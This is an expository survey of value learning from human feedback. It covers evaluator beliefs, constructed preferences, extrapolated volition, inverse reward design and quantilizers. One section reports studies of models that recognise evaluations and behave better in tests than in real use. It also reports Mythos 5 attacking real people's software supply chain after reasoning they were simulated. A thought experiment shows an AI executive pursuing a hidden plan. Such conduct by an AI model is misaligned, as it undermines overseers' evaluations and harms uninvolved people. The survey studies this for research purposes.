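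Grandmasters and AlphaZero both play to win. The lessons changed the players' view of how to win, and the new puzzles had solutions to check their answers against. A short course on moss may change a driver's answer about what she wants, and the choice of lessons can push that answer either way. A teacher could spend the hour on plants that take decades to grow, or on patients waiting for the medicine the robot carries, without saying anything false. Whether she had a preference before the course is a separate question. Teaching is safest for the factual half of the problem, where one can test what she has learned before asking what she wants.

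### Working out what the evaluator thought she saw

Where teaching isn't practical, a program can try to allow for the evaluator's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching the video mistook this for a grasp and approved. If a program attributes their approval to what the hand did, it learns that hovering is good. Accounting for what the people believed lets it learn, correctly, that they like grasping.

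Lang and Forré turn this into a general method. They assume that people judge behaviour by features, and that the value of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega$$

$\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how much of feature $\omega$ the trajectory really contains, and $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes that feature. When the person scores an observation $o$, such as a video, she uses the amounts she believes are there, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$:

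$$G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Because the weights are the same in both formulas, a program given her beliefs can infer the weights from her scores and then apply them to what really happened.

In one of their examples, a child scores four stories, and the program knows how much of each feature the child finds in them:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's score |
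|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only weights that fit are −2, 2, 1 and −1, from left to right. With these the program can score any story whose features it can measure, including one far too long for the child to follow. Four judgements are enough for any number of stories because there are four features.

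The interesting case is the one in which the scores don't determine the weights. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the function that turns weights into the person's scores, $\Lambda$ for the one that turns them into true values, and $\mathcal{V}$ for the weights that the program considers possible (a linear space). Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity is

$$\Lambda(\ker\mathcal{E}\cap\mathcal{V})$$

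The ambiguity consists of all the ways the true values could change when the weights change but the person's scores all stay the same. There is no ambiguity if the feature amounts of every possible trajectory are weighted sums of the amounts she believed she saw in the observations.

For example, a reviewer might score four pieces of computer code and miss a security hole in one of them. Because she never believes a hole is present, her scores are compatible with any weight she might give to security holes, including a positive one. Adding a fifth piece in which she notices a hole removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the first one, as long as the program accounts for her missing it.

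Similarly, suppose a driver watches the robot cross 5 metres of moss, mistakes it for grass and gives the clip −15. A program that wrongly assumes she recognised the moss will infer a penalty of 3 per metre for moss, and nothing in that clip will reveal the error. A program with a correct model of her beliefs will assign that penalty to grass and infer nothing about moss. If she then recognises the moss in a close-up and gives the same crossing −200, this second program can infer a penalty of 40 per metre for moss and correct its value for the first clip without asking her to rate it again.

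Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, or of what they believe about each video. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true model allows, in which case they say it "covers" the true model. The richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity because it allows more possibilities, but if the scores rule out all the wrong ones, the answer is still exact. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained model, which may contain human concepts in some linear combination. This is a proposal in a theoretical paper, and without some further assumption about what people like, the method can't determine a weight for a feature that no evaluator has ever believed was present.

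### Beliefs about what the agent can do

People's judgements also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Someone who sees a clip of the car driving neatly along the cliff may still prefer a clip of it driving inland, because she doubts the car will manage the next bend.

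The researchers tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one, all showing legal driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers trimmed the groups to 46 each.

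The people who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we drew one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. This is decent evidence that such beliefs can change preferences, but not that the change is usually large.

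A learner that ignores these beliefs will misread the answers. It would infer that the second group dislikes fast driving, when they may only dislike fast driving by a car that crashes. Dandekar and colleagues simulated the consequences on a small grid with a goal and a cliff. An agent that always moved as intended earned 7.9 points when the labels came from a simulated person who assumed it would, and 3.5 when that person assumed half its moves would be random. When half the agent's moves really were random, it scored −7.4 with labels from a person who assumed this and −8.5 with labels from one who assumed it always moved as intended. But the correct assumption didn't always lead to the higher score. When 10% of moves were random, the agent earned 1.5 points if the person assumed that rate and 3.1 if the person assumed no random moves.

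When an agent becomes more capable than its teachers, people are likely to misjudge it by what it used to be able to do. A driver who remembers the robot rolling back down the bank may reject any clip in which it goes near a slope. Her answer made sense for the old robot, and it would be a mistake to record it as a dislike of slopes.

### When the agent recognises the test

Every method so far takes the behaviour under review at face value. That is reasonable for a chess program, but a capable language model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor,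 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found a connection between awareness of a test and a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, both of which a reader needs to correct for it.

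In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using a single, rather artificial task, and calls it very tentative.

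At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but they did much better when told correctly what it was meant to measure, and much worse when told incorrectly. The models seem to respond to what they think the tester is looking for, which they sometimes misjudge.

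A robot that encounters a patch of moss in a simulation might guess that the test is about care for plants and drive around it, or that the test is about speed and drive across. Either way, we would learn little about what the robot does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

When a robot recognises a test, though, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence than its bad behaviour. Suppose a robot with the right preference avoids the moss 99% of the time everywhere, while one with the wrong preference avoids it 90% of the time in tests it recognises and 10% of the time elsewhere. Good behaviour then favours the right preference by only 1.1 to 1 in a recognised test, compared with 9.9 to 1 in an unrecognised one. Bad behaviour in a recognised test still favours the wrong preference by 10 to 1.

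During an AISI security test in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

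The most direct remedy is to measure and track the gap between tests and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. This requires real cases that resemble the test, which the first robot to cross the bank won't have.

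## Whether people have preferences about unfamiliar situations

A program can infer the driver's penalty for moss only if she has one, and she may never have thought about moss. If no fact about her makes a penalty of 3 per metre more accurate than one of 40, more data on her won't help the program choose between them.

### The case for a hidden preference

People often seem to discover what they like. Someone who has never tasted durian may hate the first bite, and it's natural to say that her senses of smell and taste already determined that she would. A prediction that she would hate it was already right, even though she had no opinion. Perhaps the driver's attitude to moss is likewise a fact about her that nothing in her life has yet revealed.

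*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), describes a version of this view in which people gradually learn what they want, and a system should aim at the preferences they are learning about. *What is ambitious value learning?* takes the idea as far as it will go. It imagines a system with unlimited computing power that can put a person in any simulated situation, with invented memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. (Even then, someone would have to tell her goals from her mistakes, which behaviour alone can't do.)

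In the discussion of that essay, a reader objected that somebody with different memories is a different person. If we gave the driver memories of a childhood spent gardening, we would learn a gardener's opinion of moss rather than her own. The essay's author suggested keeping the driver's real memories and adding new experiences from today onwards. This answers the objection, but the author conceded that the driver's goals might still depend on which convincing arguments she hears.

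Durian looks like a clear case of a hidden preference because almost any way of finding out whether someone likes it gives the same result. If the driver's answer about moss depended heavily on how someone asked the question, it would be harder to believe that the driver already had a preference before being asked.

### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists have been testing this since the late 1960s, mostly with gambles. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the work, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

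| Bet | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. They seem to give the odds more weight when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with an experiment that dealt with thirteen possible flaws, but people still chose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

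Since the two bets are equally good on average, perhaps the players didn't care much which one they got. That explanation works less well for a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would pick that programme. In an experiment closer to the moss example, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

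Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. How worrying this is depends on what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* points out that if it means only that context affects preferences, then all preferences are constructed. The stronger claim is that nothing about the person favoured one answer over another before they were asked.

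The experiments don't prove the stronger claim. Biased questions could produce inconsistent answers about a real preference, just as a faulty thermometer can give different readings of the same temperature. The reversals did eventually disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have found out what they wanted, or they may have learned to make their answers agree to avoid losing money. Either way, someone facing a situation for the first time has had no such practice.

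### The AI chief executive's teddy bears

A person's values may settle only part of what they prefer in an unfamiliar situation, which is a middle case between having a complete hidden preference and having none. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with an invented case in *Beyond the human training distribution*.

A company uses examples of good and bad business decisions to train an AI chief executive to raise its share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. Everything that follows is part of the AI's plan. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. The teddies bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts very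 well.

Two things here go beyond the training examples. The first is that the AI has found a way to benefit shareholders while the share price falls to zero. This is new to the AI but raises no new moral question for people, who can compare what the teddies are worth to their owners with what the shares were worth. The second is the creation of the teddies, which is new to people too. Most of us have no ready opinion about semi-sentient toys made with human tissue, but we can compare them to pets, servants or medical uses of human tissue, and we would want to know whether they suffer.

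Armstrong doesn't know whether he would approve. He thinks a person's verdict may depend on which comparison comes to mind first or how she heard the story, so her values are underdefined. But he denies that they are undefined, because people usually extend their values to new cases without doing anything absurd. Hardly anyone would conclude that the moral thing to do is hack the stock ticker to show a higher price.

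People plausibly have preferences about unfamiliar situations, although the evidence is thin. That evidence is how people have coped with new situations so far, and Armstrong concedes that people sometimes extend their values in evil directions. People also use the same values they are extending to judge what is absurd.

We can make "underdefined but not undefined" more exact by giving the driver a range of penalties instead of a single number. Suppose her penalty for moss could be anywhere from 3 to 40 per metre, depending on what moss first reminds her of. Her total penalty for crossing 5 metres is then between 15 and 200. Whichever comparison comes first, she would rather take a 10-metre detour on dirt than cross, and she would rather cross than take a 300-metre detour. She has no preference yet between crossing and the actual detour of 20 metres.

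Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between crossing and a 20-metre detour, shortening the detour by a metre would make her prefer it to crossing. In a preferential gap, she is as undecided between crossing and a 19-metre detour as she was before, although she certainly prefers 19 metres to 20.

### When a concept comes apart

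Armstrong traces such gaps to what he calls model splintering. People state their values using concepts that work in the world they know. When they or their machines adopt a more detailed model of the world or meet a wider range of situations, one concept may turn out to be several that had always occurred together.

On the near side of the bank, for example, everything green was also soft and quick to grow back, and the drivers called it grass. Their penalty of 3 per metre could be divided among these features in any way that adds up:

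$$\text{penalty}=a\cdot\text{green}+b\cdot\text{soft}+c\cdot\text{quick to grow back},\qquad a+b+c=3$$

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. Moss is green and soft but slow to grow back, so its penalty is $a+b$, or $3-c$. If growing back quickly makes no difference, $c=0$ and the penalty for moss is 3. If the drivers would mind green things far more if they didn't grow back quickly, $c$ could be −37 and the penalty for moss would be 40. Both ways of dividing the penalty fit the drivers' judgment of grass exactly.

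A robot can run into this problem even when the driver doesn't. She may already have the finer concepts and never have needed to mention them, in which case the robot can ask her. But her own concept may also splinter, and then she has to decide how to extend it.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an example in which only the machine has trouble with the unfamiliar situation. Programmers train a system to make diamond, which they define by how carbon atoms bond to one another. The system then replaces its atomic model of physics with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. It may no longer find any carbon atoms, and so become indifferent to nearly everything. This is hard to fix, but there is a right answer, because the programmers meant atoms with six protons when they specified carbon.

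Armstrong gives the example of honour, which people in many societies felt was a single, definite thing. The concept has since split into reputation, integrity, rank, chastity and several others. If Homer had been able to program a machine to increase people's honour, perhaps no fact about Homer would determine which of these it should pursue today. Armstrong expects "happiness" to split in the same way, for instance if we ever have to decide whether a being with no continuous experience or sense of identity can be happy.

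### What a person would want on reflection

Even if the driver has no view about moss today, she might form one after learning about it and thinking it over. Ideal-adviser theories in philosophy similarly define what is good for a person, roughly, as what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want.

Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a goal for AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. He wants box B in the sense that matters, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together,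 to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as a goal for an autonomous superintelligence, but only if its designers trust their ability to give it such a complicated goal.

The approach is attractive because it corrects mistakes without ignoring the person who made them. If the driver approves of crossing because she believes moss recovers in a week, when it takes 40 years, acting on her approval is like giving Fred box A.

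Reflection doesn't always give a clear result, and Yudkowsky named three measures of how far it falls short. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts herself, as when she would complain whether or not she got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. In Fred's case, the distance to wanting the box with the diamond is short, since he would agree as soon as he saw into the boxes. At a long distance, he would find his extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

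### Whether reflection gives one answer

The order in which the driver hears the arguments may matter. Suppose she forms a first impression of the moss from one comparison and then moves a third of the way towards each new one, a little like the players who adjusted their prices too little. If she thinks of grass first (a penalty of 3 per metre) and an ancient tree second (40), she ends up at about 15 per metre. In the reverse order, she ends up at about 28. Her penalty for crossing 5 metres of moss is therefore either 77 or 138.

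In this example, reflection narrows her range without reducing it to a single number. That is enough to settle the original question, because she would now take the 20-metre detour whichever comparison came first. If the detour were 100 metres, her decision would still depend on the order. So an order effect doesn't rule out the reflective approach in general, but it's a serious problem wherever it changes what she would do.

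The result also depends on how we idealise the driver: what we teach her, whether we remove her impatience or her sentimentality, and when we stop. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random grid in Conway's Game of Life could end up empty. If enough learning could turn one into the other, it's hard to see why the scientist's wishes should determine what happens to the hunter-gatherer.

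The philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty about comparing whole lives. To judge fairly between two lives, an ideal adviser would apparently have to know what each is like from the inside, but having lived one would affect how the adviser experienced the other. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky doubted that the adviser should adopt the attitudes each life produces. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason to give him any now. In his view, the adviser should judge possible futures by the person's present values, which include caring about what her future selves will want.

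This works well for heroin, where most people already reject the change. It works less well for the experiences that the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses in *Transformative Experience* (2014), such as having a first child. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for them, and that it may also change what they care about most. If a woman who doesn't want children would be glad of them once she had them, her present and later values support opposite choices, and neither set is simply a mistake. Similarly, a driver who spends a year restoring moss may come to love it, and we can't say whether she learned its value or became someone who values it.

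Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as the limit of aiming at informed preferences. That target makes sense when people change their minds because they have learned something, but it gives a system no guidance when people's values have changed without their becoming better informed. Weighting a person's past, present and future preferences would give a definite answer, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

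### Preferences about extending preferences

People may have views about how to settle such questions. The driver might want to learn the facts about moss before deciding, to hear both sides, and not to let a clever system talk her into anything. CEV allows for such views, since Yudkowsky wants people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed learning people's values in two stages. The system would first learn how people want to work out their values, for example in a safe place with time to talk to others, and with help but no pressure from the AI. It would then learn their values only from lives in which they reflect that way. The author replied that this assumes people are right about how they want to reflect. The reader agreed that they might be wrong, and gave himself as an example. He said he wants to be free from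 manipulation only because he doesn't know how to let an AI change his mind safely, and that if he did, he might well allow it.

Views about reflection are also preferences, which people formed in familiar situations and may be constructing as they speak. Appealing to them may make the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. For example, people who disagree about moss may still agree that nobody should settle the matter by lying to them, and that agreement alone rules out many ways of extending their values.

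Another reply is to accept that there are several answers. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes simulating versions of a person that developed along different paths, then letting them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. Yudkowsky saw no danger in including too many voices, apart from the computation they would require. But someone has to decide which versions to include and how many votes each gets. One reader also asked why voting should settle disagreements within a person when few people think it fully settles how to weigh different people's interests.

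### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target in any case. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. To predict how someone would judge a new option, we need to know the reasons and values she builds her preferences from. Even then, her values may conflict, and she may want things she has no right to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on.

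They argue that much current training already works this way, although researchers describe it as learning preferences. Companies that ask people to compare two answers usually want to know which is more truthful or follows the instructions better, not which the rater would enjoy. For a general assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does. Such an assistant doesn't assume that what a person prefers in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people.

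The best argument for norms here is that they can give an answer where an individual has none. A human courier who comes to a bed of moss can follow a rule to keep to the paths without knowing each customer's penalty per metre. The rule can also protect people whose wishes nobody recorded, such as the park keeper and later visitors.

However, people write norms for situations they know, and norms can splinter too. The AI chief executive broke no law by making the teddies, because the ban came afterwards. Existing norms about toys, pets and human tissue conflict over the teddies, just as a single person's comparisons do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that norms can also be unjust, and they leave society to work out the standards for general assistants. Norms have an advantage, though, because a society can settle an open question through means such as public debate and legislation, and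 then hold everyone to the result. But this takes time, and a machine may reach the situation before society has settled the question.

### Estimating, asking, simulating or refraining

These views give different advice from the same evidence. Suppose the driver's answers imply a penalty of 3 per metre when she chooses between routes, and 40 when she puts a price on the moss.

If she has a hidden preference, both answers are imperfect measurements of it, and the robot should estimate it. The robot could correct for known biases and collect more answers. Without better information, it might take the average, 21.5.

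If she constructs her preferences, the average is a number she has never held under any description. The robot should give her the relevant facts and then ask her, recognising that its question helps to create the answer. Slovic and two colleagues advised people who survey the public about the environment to work as architects of values rather than archaeologists. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean, who argued that doctors who help patients decide are helping to build their preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating them. A system must also know what to ask about. Soares imagines one that spends a week asking its operators about wind patterns and another week asking about elevation, and asks about what they care about only long after they have lost interest.

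If the target is what a person would want on reflection, a robot should simulate her reflecting in many ways and see whether the results agree. Yudkowsky wanted an early system to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess when the results are too chaotic. He also wanted it to be more willing to prevent things than to promote them. If people's distant future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, that may not be a good reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

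If norms should guide the robot, it should do what a good courier would do and not act where its role doesn't authorize it to. But not acting could harm a patient who is waiting for the medicine on board, so a good norm would have to allow for emergencies. The chief executive had no emergency, and it should have raised the question before growing the first teddy, because afterwards there may be one more creature whose preferences count.

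## Acting cautiously where the reward is unknown

An agent may have to act before anyone has settled what people want in the situation it has reached. Suppose it is choosing for the walker at the fork. It gives the third branch a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, and it has a safe option worth 2. The third branch has an expected value of $0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4$, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it. An agent that judges each option by the worst outcome it considers possible compares −50 with 2 and takes the safe option.

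The first agent would play safe only if the chance of the bad case rose above 13%. The second would play safe even if that chance were one in a million, as long as it considered the case possible. Other rules fall between these two, such as judging an option by its average over a chosen share of the worst cases. The third branch averages −20 over the worst 20% of cases and 2.5 over the worst 80%, so an agent using the 80% share would enter it. The two options tie when the share is 75%.

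An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, and no rule for handling risk can work with that alone, so the agent first needs a range of rewards that could be right.

### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method behind the lava example at the start, gets such a range from a scoring rule that an engineer has written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the rule as evidence of what she wants, in the way that IRL treats a demonstration. They assume that she tends to write rules that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the list of weights she wrote, $w^*$ the list that captures what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

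$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot collects on average when it follows her rule in $\tilde M$, and a larger $\beta$ means a better engineer. Bayes' rule turns this round:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the numerator's exponential over all the rules she could have written, so a candidate $w$ doesn't become more probable just by assigning high reward to everything the robot could do.

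If the training environment contains no moss, the moss entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every rule the designer could have written. Changing the moss weight in $w$ then changes neither the exponential nor $\tilde Z(w)$. Provided the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's uncertainty about the moss weight stays the same, whatever number her rule gives it. This is the right conclusion if she never thought about moss. But if she deliberately included a penalty of 40, the method ignores it, so the robot needs to know which environments she had in mind.

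Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require working out the robot's behaviour under every possible rule, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rules. The other has the robot treat the behaviour her rule produces as $\beta$ demonstrations and run ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on them.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Averaging over the range of rewards would waste it, because the average is just another single reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory $\xi$ that does best under whichever of them is least favourable to it:

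$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\;w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

In a variant, the planner picks the least favourable weights separately at every step. This is more cautious, and it worked much better in a preliminary comparison. The suspected cause is the sampling. If the planner must use one set of weights for the whole trajectory, a single sampled set has to contain the worst case for every kind of ground at once.

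Worst-case planning also has an awkward feature that expected value doesn't have, which is that the choice can depend on where the scale has its zero. Take the robot's choice between 5 metres of moss and 20 metres of dirt, with moss penalties of 3 and 40 both possible:

| Score measured relative to | Option | If moss costs 3 | If moss costs 40 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Cross | −15 | −200 | −200 |
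| Standing still | Go round | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Crossing | Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing | Go round | −5 | +180 | −5 |

The two halves of the table describe the same preferences, but the robot's choice depends on the zero point. It takes the detour when standing still is the zero point, but drives over the moss when crossing is, because in the worst case the detour is 5 points worse than crossing.

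Someone therefore has to choose a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the robot's starting state, the average behaviour in training, and a quantity that reflects how much reward is available overall under each set of weights. Average training behaviour worked best in their tests, and they attributed this to the test maps being similar to the training maps. The third baseline resembles an older rule from statistics, Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible regret. That rule compares each option with the best one available under the same hypothesis, so shifting the zero point of the rewards doesn't change the choice. Here the largest regret is 180 points for crossing and 5 for going round, so the robot goes round.

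### Lavaland

The experiments used small grid maps of dirt, grass and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. The researchers compared how often two robots drove onto lava: one that took the written rule literally, and one that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

In the easiest condition, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, with an arbitrary weight in the written rule. In a second condition, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the tests lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. Whichever sensor the literal robot's rule relied on could mislead it. The cautious robot allowed for the possibility that either sensor could be the one that mattered, so it headed for targets that both sensors identified as targets. In both conditions, the cautious robot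 reliably avoided the lava.

The other two conditions are closer to the moss problem, because lava had no feature of its own. Each kind of ground produced a noisy pattern of 50 numbers. In one condition, the researchers fitted the written rule directly to these patterns, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, scored 0.1, −0.2 and 1 respectively. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as it had when lava had its own feature. Lava produced patterns unlike any in training, so weights that would penalise it fitted the training behaviour as well as weights that wouldn't.

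In the last version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the robot saw only the classifier's output. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and there was a fair chance it would mistake at least one lava square on the map for a target. Worst-case planning can't help much with a square that the robot takes for a target, because targets are good under every reward function the robot considers possible.

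These are encouraging results on a toy problem. The robot could list every route, the true reward really was a weighted sum of the observed numbers, and the only unfamiliar thing on the map was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same planner would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as "a giant pot of gold".

### Narrowing the range as new features appear

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines this kind of caution with questions to a person, so that the agent is cautious only while it needs to be. An earlier method, active inverse reward design, asks a person which of several candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in a single training environment. Liampas's agent collects the environments it encounters in deployment and, once it has a batch, asks the same question about each one.

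In tests on 12-by-12 grids, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions. The single-environment method took about 50 questions to get close to the best behaviour and never identified the reward exactly. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 questions, depending on the size and number of batches, or about 40 when every batch introduced new features. While the agent was still very unsure of the reward, the risk-averse planner roughly halved the variance of its expected results.

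Until then the cautious agent achieved little. Pictures of its routes show it hanging about near the start, a failure that Liampas calls "blindness to success". The planner that did best overall subtracted the variance of the possible rewards from their average. At the fork, this rule behaves oddly. The variance of the third branch is 324, so the agent scores it at $4-324=-320$ and would rather accept a certain loss of 300. It would also turn down a branch worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 70 with probability 0.1, which has the same variance, in favour of a certain 2. (Dividing every reward by 1,000 reverses both choices, because the variance shrinks by a factor of a million.)

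### Choosing among things a person might do

Another cautious approach is to leave the reward as it is and limit how far the agent's behaviour can depart from that of people. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution $D$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

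The best-known result about quantilizers takes two lines to prove. The actions in the top share have a total probability of $q$ under $D$, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be a harm that the estimates leave out. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

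According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm from relying on $D$. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

We can try this on the earlier example in which one route in 1,000 had an estimated value of 6 but a true value of −10.

| Share $q$ | Chance of taking a bad route | Average true value |
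|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying people) | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −10 |

The quantilizer gets most of the benefit of choosing carefully as long as $q$ is well above the frequency of bad routes, but the agent doesn't know that frequency.

No other strategy has a better guarantee against this kind of harm, because all of the harm might come from the action whose probability the agent has raised most. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent can do far worse if it always takes the action with the best combination of estimated value and human likeness. When there are very many possible actions, people take each one very rarely, so an agent that always takes one of them has raised its probability enormously.

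The bound applies to a single decision. If the robot quantilizes ten turns separately with $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of turns can be $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is for a human driver. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Quantilizing whole routes avoids this multiplication but requires a distribution over whole routes.

The guarantee also assumes that whatever the estimates leave out can only be bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when this assumption fails. If people occasionally do something enormously valuable that the estimates miss, and this offsets equally large harms, a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Only exact imitation still has a guarantee in that case. If the hidden losses are limited in size, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or optimising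 outright.

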